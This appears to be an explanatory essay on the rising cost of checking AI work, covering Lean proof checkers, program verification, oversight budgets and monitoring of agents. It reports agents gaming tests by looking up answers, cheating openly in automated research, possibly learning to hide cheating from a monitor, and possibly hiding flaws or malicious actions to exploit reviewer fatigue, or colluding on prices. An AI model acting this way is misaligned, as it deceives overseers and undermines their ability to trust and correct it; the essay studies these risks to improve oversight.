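A proof checker with a bug could still accept a false theorem. For years people found very few serious bugs in Lean, but in 2026 AI models became good at finding them. One proof got past both Lean's kernel and an older version of nanoda, another checker. According to a discussion of the *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, the proof had to exploit two unrelated bugs, one in each checker.

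Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that Lean's developers encouraged people to write more proof checkers, and that there are now 36. Breitner also built con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it never accepts a false theorem, assuming that standard set theory is sound. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent exploit a Lean bug without being told to.

Proof checkers are far more dependable than panels of AI reviewers. Reviewers from different companies often miss the same errors, and nobody can prove that a given panel won't.

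### What people still have to read

In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, sets out four further tests that AI-written Lean code must pass before anyone relies on it. The formal statement must match the informal one, the code must compile, it must prove that statement, and the proof must not depend on a bug in the kernel. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirmed all four within about a day of Alpöge's release. Computers can do nearly all of this checking, but a person has to read the statement for the first test.

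The statements and the list of axioms for this proof come to about twenty lines. The compact edition of a later version has only about 76,000 lines, but a reader has to check the same statements. The amount of human reading therefore doesn't depend on the length of the proof, so its growth exponent is zero.

The lines need careful reading, though. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* removes each condition in turn. Without the condition that excludes negative even numbers, the statement is false, because the zeta function is zero at −2.

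Another condition excludes the number 1, where the zeta function has no value. Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so the library's definition assigns one there, about −0.977. David Loeffler's first formal version of the hypothesis left out this condition, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed the problem. If the assigned value had been zero, that version would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. A reader who checked only the formal statement would miss this, because the cause is in the library's definition of the zeta function.

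OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its October theorems, but in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, according to a passage by Buzzard that theHigherGeometer quotes. One paper contains a claimed proof of a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the conjecture, but someone who saw that it compiled could easily have assumed so.

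Reviewers of ordinary prose have no equivalent of the kernel. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) recounts that readers using AI models reported problems within hours. AI review found flaws quickly, but finding none would not have shown that the draft was correct.

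### Proving that programs are correct

seL4, a small operating-system kernel, is the usual benchmark for how much human work it takes to verify software. A kernel is the core program that controls memory and hardware. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that designing and writing seL4 took about 2.2 person-years. Proving that its 8,700 lines of C code matched their specification took about 20 person-years, of which 9 went into tools and methods that others could reuse.

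The checking ratio was 5 if only the 11 person-years of proof work specific to seL4 are counted. At 2,000 hours per year, that work took about two and a half hours for every line of code. The proof was about 200,000 lines long.

In a 2015 study of the seL4 proofs and several others, Daniel Matichuk and colleagues found that proof length grew with roughly the square of the size of the statement being proved, including the definitions it depends on. If code and specification grow together, a program ten times as large would need a proof about a hundred times as long. Engineers can shorten the proof by dividing the program into parts with simple connections between them.

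AI systems have made proofs much easier to produce. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave language models thousands of formal specifications and asked for programs with machine-checked proofs. The models succeeded on 27 percent of the specifications in Lean, 44 percent in a verified form of Rust and 82 percent in Dafny, a language whose tools fill in much of the proof automatically. Most of the programs were short. A year later, Claude produced no-crash proofs for compiled libraries.

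Con-leche is a more demanding example because it has to be correct for every proof anyone might give it. Breitner began an earlier design with Claude's help on July 30, abandoned it because it was too slow, and had con-leche ready in time for Alpöge's proof in November.

### The cost of saying what is correct

Making proofs easier to produce doesn't reduce the work of writing a specification. Suppose a company wants a program that sorts a list but specifies only that the output must be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and a computer can prove that it does. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

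This mistake is easy to see in a sorting program and much harder in a payroll system. Suppose writing the specification for a payroll system costs $50,000 in experts' time and proving the program correct costs $450,000. If AI systems make the proof a hundred times cheaper, the total falls from $500,000 to $54,500, and the specification's share rises from 10 to 92 percent. Making the proof free would then save only 8 percent of the remaining cost.

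Proving a property that every program should have reduces the work of writing specifications. "Never crashes" means nearly the same thing for an image library as for a font library, so Claude could work through 123 libraries without experts defining what each one was for. However, proving that a library never crashes does not establish that it returns correct answers.

Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes writing a complete blogging website in Lean, a language designed for proofs. Only a few of the site's properties have proofs, and ordinary test suites define what the rest of it has to do.

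The specification also has to describe the world around the program. The original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler and the hardware worked correctly. Later proofs that seL4 prevents programs from reading each other's secrets were valid, but their model of the processor left out how long operations take. In 2018, the Spectre and Meltdown attacks showed that programs could steal secrets by measuring those times.

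The problem is worse in fields further from computing. Jake Taylor's *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) contrasts mathematics, where anyone can check OpenAI's proofs in minutes, with engineering, biotechnology and defense, where verification lags behind. Taylor has an interest in this gap because he runs a company that builds AI systems for verified engineering, but it is hard to dispute that nobody has a complete formal model of a cell or a battlefield.

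### When the checker is only a stand-in

Most software has no formal specification. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team argues that for coding agents, checking a solution has become harder than producing one. People often can't say everything they want until they see a counterexample, so every test or AI judge only approximates what they want. Training then widens the gap between the two, because the agent learns to exploit it.

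The team concludes that no fixed checker can keep guiding an agent that keeps improving. It wants checks that are cheap enough for training, faithful to what people want and resistant to gaming, and says that most existing methods achieve only two of the three. Unit tests are cheap and fairly hard to game, but they cover little of what people want. Expert review is faithful and hard to game, but too expensive to use at scale.

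Its main experiment trained a Qwen model to fix problems in real software, with rewards based on tests of the repaired code. The researchers had removed later fixes from the code's history and disabled internet access where a task didn't need it, but the agent still looked up existing solutions in 4.3 percent of its training runs. It passed the tests in 72 percent of those runs, compared with 60 percent overall, so training rewarded looking up the answer.

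The researchers then added a monitor that examined each run for signs of cheating and reduced the reward when it found any. After each stage of training, an AI reviewer looked through a sample of runs for new tricks, and the researchers added recurring ones to the monitor's list. The table shows averages over three sets of tasks.

| Result | Trained without monitor | Trained with monitor |
|---|---|---|
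| Passed the tests, no cheating detected | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed the tests, cheating detected | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed the tests, total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

A company that looked only at test results would have chosen the model on the left, which solved far fewer problems without cheating. But the same monitor both penalized and measured cheating, so the 0.6 percent excludes any cheating the agent learned to hide from it.

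Web pages were harder to check, because code that runs without errors can still produce an ugly or confusing page. AI judges scored pages against checklists averaging about 26 items. Their overall rankings of eight models correlated closely with people's (0.81 to 0.91), but they agreed with people on only 34 to 41 percent of individual comparisons. Such a judge may be good enough for choosing between models but unreliable for assessing a particular page.

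When judges looked only at code and screenshots during training, the agent learned to raise its score by writing longer and longer code. A system that clicked through each page in a real browser gave better results. It planned all its clicks in advance, because choosing each click after seeing the result of the previous one would have cost too much.

An agent's users know best what they wanted, but they rarely say whether they got it. A model labeled 535,737 exchanges between Alibaba's engineers and a coding assistant. Excluding opening requests, 20.0 percent of the engineers' messages were negative about the assistant's work and 3.5 percent were positive. The other 76.6 percent were neutral, usually because the engineer moved on to the next request.

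These experiments show that one set of checks stopped working and that updating it helped, but not what the updates cost or whether that cost rises as agents improve. Lean is an important exception to the team's conclusion. Its developers had to fix bugs, but its basic rules for accepting a proof have kept working while AI systems went from simple exercises to the Riemann hypothesis. The rules have lasted because a formal statement captures everything the checker has to establish. A fixed checker is much more likely to fail when people can't state exactly what they want.

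### Judging research proposals

There is no formal test for which safety research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well AI models judge this by comparing their choices with those of experienced safety researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. For each research question, four researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Models then had to say which of two proposals the researchers preferred.

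The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other human researchers. Guessing would have scored 50 percent. The test has only 92 pairs, so each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Almost all the models scored close enough to 50 percent that they may have been guessing.

Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near 50 percent, although both were among the best models on general tests of agents. Being good at long tasks therefore doesn't seem to make a model good at judging research. Baig and colleagues still think future models could close the gap with people, partly because Fable 5 scored 69 percent on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions.

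Human judgment was also less reliable than it appears from the 77 percent agreement rate. Before the discussions, researchers agreed only an estimated 53 percent of the time. Some of these early disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal. Agreement after the discussions was 68 percent when Baig and colleagues kept only the judgments that people felt strongly confident about, and 77 percent when they also dropped pairs with similar scores.

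Both people and models might do better with more time. A reader commenting on *TASTE* estimated that each researcher spent only about 10 minutes per proposal, including discussion, and that Fable 5 used very few tokens. Even at that pace, four researchers at $100 an hour would cost about $67 per proposal, probably far more than the model's writing cost.

### Research with a score to improve

AI systems do much better at safety research when a benchmark can score the results. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents ten problems that public benchmarks measure, such as deception and sycophancy. The agents proposed training methods and data, tested them and used the scores to improve them.

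Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that AI agents reduced all ten alignment problems without making the models less capable. On deception, the agents' methods closed 85 percent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, while human researchers' ideas closed 20 percent. This comparison favors the agents, because the 85 percent is for their best ideas after repeated testing and the 20 percent is for the average human idea. The agents' methods also worked on benchmarks they hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

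This kind of research is also cheap. For an earlier experiment, Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* reports a cost of about $18,000 for 800 hours of work by AI agents, or $22 an hour. The agents looked for ways to train a model without correct labels, and they closed 97 percent of the performance gap to a model trained with correct labels. If a reviewer costs $100 an hour, checking costs more than the research when each hour of the agents' work takes more than about 13 minutes to review.

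*Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three research projects by AI agents at the organization Arcadia Impact. Each run produced a couple of hundred pull requests full of jargon. If a pull request takes 15 minutes to read, 200 of them take 50 hours, and reviews may well take longer than that. Researchers who read the pull requests often came away with the wrong impression. The agents sometimes cheated openly to raise their scores, and the scores often didn't measure what mattered to the research.

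Researchers can use a benchmark to confirm that a model deceives people less often on a set of tasks, but they still have to judge whether those tasks represent the situations that matter. Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated research could persuade people that a badly misaligned model is safe, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. Companies that rely on this research to decide whether a model is safe could therefore make serious mistakes.

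### Time spent reviewing

Controlled measurements of how long people spend reviewing AI-written code are hard to keep current. In an experiment that METR published in July 2025, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided which tasks they could use AI for. Screen recordings showed they spent about 9 percent of their time on AI-assisted tasks reviewing and cleaning up what the AI had written. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions and took 19 percent longer with AI.

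Today's agents are far more capable, so the slowdown may no longer occur. The share of time programmers spend on review could have fallen, because better code needs less fixing, or risen, because a programmer who hands whole projects to agents has little left to do except review.

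## How to spend a limited oversight budget

OpenAI's estimate that monitoring takes 20 percent as much compute as the work it covers is a starting point for a projection. Suppose the growth exponent is 1.2. The checking ratio then grows as the 0.2 power of production cost per task, and it reaches 50 percent when

$0.2 \times x^{0.2} = 0.5$

where x is how many times production cost per task has grown. The solution is $2.5^5$, or about 98, which takes about 6.6 doublings.

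We can convert this to months if we assume that the compute an agent spends on a task grows in proportion to METR's time horizon. In January 2026, METR estimated the horizon's doubling time at 131 days for models released since 2023, so 6.6 doublings take about 28 months. METR's range of 107 to 161 days gives 23 to 35 months. The table also uses METR's estimate for models released since 2024 (89 days) and its long-run figure (196 days).

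| Growth exponent | Growth in cost per task before the ratio reaches 50% | 89-day doubling | 131-day doubling | 196-day doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Never reaches it | – | – | – |
| 1.1 | 9,500 times | 39 months | 57 months | 85 months |
| 1.2 | 98 times | 19 months | 28 months | 43 months |
| 1.3 | 21 times | 13 months | 19 months | 28 months |
| 1.5 | 6.3 times | 8 months | 11 months | 17 months |
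| 2.0 | 2.5 times | 4 months | 6 months | 9 months |

The exponent of 1.2 is an assumption, and nobody has measured the real one. Raising the exponent from 1.1 to 1.3 brings the date forward by more than three years at the 131-day rate, so a company can't use the projection to predict when it will run out of money for monitoring.

The conversion to months is also rough, because the time horizon doesn't measure how many tokens an agent uses. At the low end of AISI's estimate, token use grows as the 0.7 power of task length, and the 28 months become 41. The doubling time is uncertain too, because METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. It could also change if stronger experts had attempted the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

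### What to do in each case

If the ratio rises to 50 percent and a company still spends only 20 percent, it can monitor 40 percent of its work to the old standard. It then has to choose which 40 percent to monitor, or find a cheaper way to check.

If the ratio stays level, the company can afford the computing and is more likely to run short of human attention. With an exponent of 0.8, the same 98-fold growth would lower the ratio to 8 percent. The company could use the savings to monitor work it now leaves out, or to check each task more thoroughly.

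| Strategy | What it saves | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Require work to come with its own evidence | Most of the search for errors | Good work that the producer can't justify |
| Narrow what an agent may do | Checks on situations that can no longer arise | Tasks that need wider access |
| Check a random sample in depth | Most reviews | Rare failures outside the sample |
| Concentrate on irreversible actions | Reviews of steps that people can undo | Harm that builds up through small steps |
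| Use models that are easier to monitor | Investigations and repeated reviews | Speed, money and sometimes ability |
| Share evaluation records | Duplicate tests | Independent repetition and secret test material |
| Wait until checking capacity exists | The damage from unchecked work | Time and revenue |

Companies can combine these. An agent with narrow permissions takes fewer irreversible actions, for example, which leaves more time to review each one.

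### Where checking goes when nobody watches

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that agents are valued because users don't have to inspect every step, but that the checking moves elsewhere. Before a run, someone has to decide what the agent may touch and which actions need approval. During the run, software has to keep records and be able to stop the agent. Afterwards, someone has to confirm the result and repair any damage. The total time saved is therefore less than the time a user saves by not watching.

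Shi and DiFranzo looked for these controls in 63 public research papers and other documents about agents. Forty clearly described the agent's tools and 37 the records of what it did. Only 6 clearly described a checkpoint before a consequential action, 4 a checker independent of the agent, and 2 a way to undo or repair damage. These counts show that an outsider can learn much more about what agents do than about how anyone would stop them. They don't show how common the controls are, because one person did most of the classification and companies may have controls they don't publish.

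When an AI agent supplies evidence about its own work, a reviewer needs evidence that holds up even if the agent can't be trusted, such as a proof that Lean accepts or tests the agent couldn't change. For example, a coding agent that runs a project's tests and reports the results may have edited the tests.

Shi and DiFranzo would pause the agent just before actions that are hard to reverse or that affect other people. Asking for approval at every click would defeat the purpose of delegating. An agent booking a flight should pause before the purchase and show the customer the exact itinerary, the travelers and the final price. If it only asks "Shall I proceed?", the customer has to find these out.

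Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, 20 of them hard to reverse, and each review costs $2. Reviewing only those 20 costs $40 instead of $2,000. If a run ten times as long has only five times as many such actions, the cost of reviewing them grows as run length to the power of about 0.7.

But someone has to know which actions are irreversible. Engineers can undo a change to a codebase, but not a release that others have already copied. A browser agent may recognize a "submit" button without knowing that pressing it starts a formal procedure. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, warns that rolling back an agent's actions may be impossible once they have had irreversible consequences. A missed checkpoint may therefore have been the last chance to prevent them.

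Narrower permissions reduce the number of situations to check. An agent that can choose among 20 tools at each of ten steps has about 10 trillion possible sequences of choices, while one with five tools has about 10 million. The limits have to be in the software that connects the agent to its tools. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) puts them there because an instruction in the prompt can't physically stop an agent. Permissions also have to account for other people's authority. An agent with access to a shared calendar may have no authority to cancel a colleague's meeting.

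Giving agents smaller tasks has a similar effect. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) studied 17 software developers and found that most of the tasks they delegated were fairly small, which made live monitoring optional and later review easier. Twelve of the developers worked at the same company, and computing costs hardly affected their decisions, so the study provides little evidence about oversight on a tight budget.

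### Spending human attention

More human review can make a system less safe if it tires the reviewers. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a person who approves or rejects a coding agent's actions. The reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further review until reliability reaches 20 percent. A filter decides which of 125 actions the reviewer sees.

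When the filter sent every action to the reviewer, 57 percent of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42 percent when it sent only 64 percent of the actions. Both figures are high because Turan chose mostly hard cases, and the filter handled them poorly. Sending fewer actions helped because Turan assumed the reviewer would tire, but Turan didn't measure fatigue in real people.

An attacker could exploit this fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. With 50 harmless actions and a filter that sends 88 percent of them to the reviewer, the simulated attack succeeds 40 percent of the time. If the filter sends only 26 percent, the reviewer stays alert and catches the malicious action, provided the filter passes it on. At that rate, the attacker needs about 100 harmless actions before the attack begins to work.

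Random sampling also limits the number of reviews, and an agent can't save its bad behavior for work that it knows nobody will check. The scheduler in *Incentive-Responsive Agents* randomizes its audits for this reason. It also chooses the set of checks with the best chance of catching a false claim within a budget. If check k catches a share $s_k$ of false claims, the chosen checks together catch

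$1 - \prod_k (1 - s_k)$

Suppose tests cost $1 and catch 50 percent of errors, an AI review costs $5 and catches 60 percent, and an expert costs $50 and catches 90 percent. With a budget of $10, the best choice is the tests and the AI review, which together catch 80 percent. Adding the expert raises this to 98 percent, but the expert costs more than eight times as much as the other two combined. The combined figures are lower when the checks miss the same errors. If the AI review catches everything the tests catch, the two together catch only 60 percent.

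*Minimal Oversight* (2026) proposes spending review time where it improves quality most, because a reviewer who rechecks a reliable part of a program has less time for a fragile one. If 20 percent of changes to one part are faulty, compared with 1 percent for another, an hour spent reviewing the first finds about 20 times as many faults. But an agent trying to hide a flaw would put it in the part with the good record, so that part still needs some random checks.

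Sampling works well for estimating how often agents make common mistakes and for spot-checking conclusions that would hold despite a few errors. It is poor protection against a single catastrophic action, because a sample will usually miss it, just as spot checks usually miss one bad clause in a long contract.

### Checking rules instead of every pair of agents

Agents that behave well alone may behave badly together. For example, two pricing agents might learn to keep prices high without anyone telling them to. Checking every pair quickly becomes a lot of work, since 1,000 agents form 499,500 pairs.

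In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) propose checking a set of public rules instead. The rules define the standings an agent can have, such as active, warned, fined or suspended, and what moves it from one to another. With four standings and three settings for each possible move, there are at most 48 settings to check, however many agents there are. Monitoring then takes one observation per agent. They conclude that the total work grows in proportion to the number of agents, while the work of checking pairs grows with the square of that number.

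The arithmetic is right, but the two methods establish different things. Checking the rules shows that breaking them is unprofitable, as long as the monitor catches violations. If a violation earns an agent $100, the proof requires a penalty above $100 and assumes that every violation is penalized. If the monitor catches only one violation in five, the penalty has to exceed $500.

The proof also covers only cases where one agent breaks the rules while the others obey, so it doesn't cover collusion, which involves at least two. Suppose an agent gains $100 by breaking a rule alone, but two agents gain $300 each by breaking it together. A guaranteed fine of $200 per agent deters either one from breaking the rule alone, but doesn't deter them from breaking it together.

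The work of monitoring may not stay proportional to the number of agents either. A program can measure how concentrated a market is by reading each firm's output once. But two small firms colluding in a market of 1,000 would barely change that measure, and finding them could require comparing firms pair by pair. Inspecting agents takes more work than the number of pairs suggests if three or more can collude in ways that no pair would, and less if most of the agents are copies of one model with similar instructions.

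In a companion paper with the same main title, *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had language models run two competing firms that could collude by dividing the products between them. A simple program checked for signs of collusion, such as simultaneous changes in output and heavy specialization, and imposed warnings, fines and suspensions. They ran each condition 90 times.

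| Condition | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|
| No rules | 50.0% |
| Written ban on collusion, no penalties | 44.4% |
| Rules with monitoring and penalties | 5.6% |

This is good evidence that penalties work better than instructions in such a market. But the program penalized concentration and specialization, the same two features the researchers used to measure collusion, so the agents may have colluded in ways those measures would miss. The experiment also can't show that checking rules scales better, because it had only two firms, which form a single pair. The claim is plausible when a few public measurements reveal the harm, but it is untested for large groups of agents.

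### Paying more, sharing tests or waiting

A model that is easier to monitor can be worth a higher price. In the earlier example, the small model cost $156 including monitoring, and the large one cost $100 before monitoring. The small model is therefore cheaper if monitoring the large one to the same standard costs more than $56. If the large model's monitoring ratio rose to 50 percent, its total cost would be $150, still slightly less than the small model's. At 60 percent, the total would be $160, and switching to the small model would save money.

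Companies may still prefer the model that is harder to monitor. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that safety researchers found that OpenAI's Astra reasons less in visible text. In a 2025 paper, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and his coauthors had asked developers to report such changes. AISI advises developers to protect the kinds of evidence oversight now depends on while they develop alternatives. It warns that some of this evidence could be lost unnoticed because developers don't routinely track many of the properties involved.

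Sharing evaluation records saves money without lowering the standard of the tests. If ten organizations want the results of the same $40,000 round of tests, they can split the cost and pay $4,000 each. However, a mistake in the shared tests would mislead all ten, and developers could train their models on any tasks that the testers publish.

Taylor wants the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to publish a set of standard evaluations. Taylor answers the objection that this would show adversaries what to evade by pointing out that the encryption algorithms protecting federal systems are also public. But encryption stays secure because its keys are secret, so testers who publish their methods would still need to keep at least some of the tasks secret.

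If no adequate check fits the budget, a company can wait. The delay is most useful if the company spends it increasing its capacity to check. During its slowdown in August, OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority in moving to its more secure systems. A company that waits alone may lose business to one that doesn't, which is a reason to coordinate. In September, *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) called for international coordination as well as stronger safeguards.

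### Why companies may check too little

The company that checks least can gain a competitive advantage. In Catalini and colleagues' model, firms that skip checks have lower costs. A company that pays for monitoring can't charge more for its work if customers can't distinguish it from unmonitored work. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* predicts that OpenAI's monitoring overhead will reduce profit margins and make it harder for new companies to build leading models.

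Companies also pay for some of their own failures. Experts estimated that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face break-in cost $4 million to $15 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). If monitoring costs 20 percent as much as the computing it covers, that money would pay for monitoring $20 million to $75 million of agents' computing. If a company spends much more than that on agents between incidents, the savings on investigations alone wouldn't justify full monitoring, though monitoring would also help it avoid delays and damage to its reputation.

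Catalini and colleagues favor liability, which would make companies pay for more of the harm to others. But victims have to find out whose agent caused the harm. Taylor points out that Hugging Face detected and contained the break-in five days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. If an agent cancels a traveler's booking, the traveler has far less chance of tracing the cause. Shi and DiFranzo found that only one of the 63 documents clearly described how people could challenge an action and get a remedy. They recommend giving each action an identifier that affected people can cite in a complaint.

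Requiring outside testing for all AI companies would prevent any of them from gaining an advantage by skipping tests. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 provides for a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry standards body that would test models up to 30 days before release. Thirty days would be long enough for METR's standard procedure. But AI companies would fund the body and volunteer the models, and Taylor objects that this puts the testing inside the institutions being tested. Because the system would be voluntary, a company could also skip testing by staying out.

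Taylor wants Congress to fund government evaluators who work alongside the companies' engineers. Taylor helped establish the federal AI safety effort in 2023 and recalls that its small team had neither the money nor the access to do this. Taylor takes the idea from chip manufacturing, where engineers measure a wafer after each step so they can tell which step went wrong while they can still act on it.

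Government purchasing rules could start sooner. Taylor suggests that agencies require AI systems to come with a record of which constraints were checked, how, and with how much uncertainty. Federal buyers have required validated cryptographic products under a similar program, which has run since 1995. Requiring these records would give companies a commercial reason to check more and would also help Taylor's own verification business. It would have little direct effect on companies that don't sell to the government.
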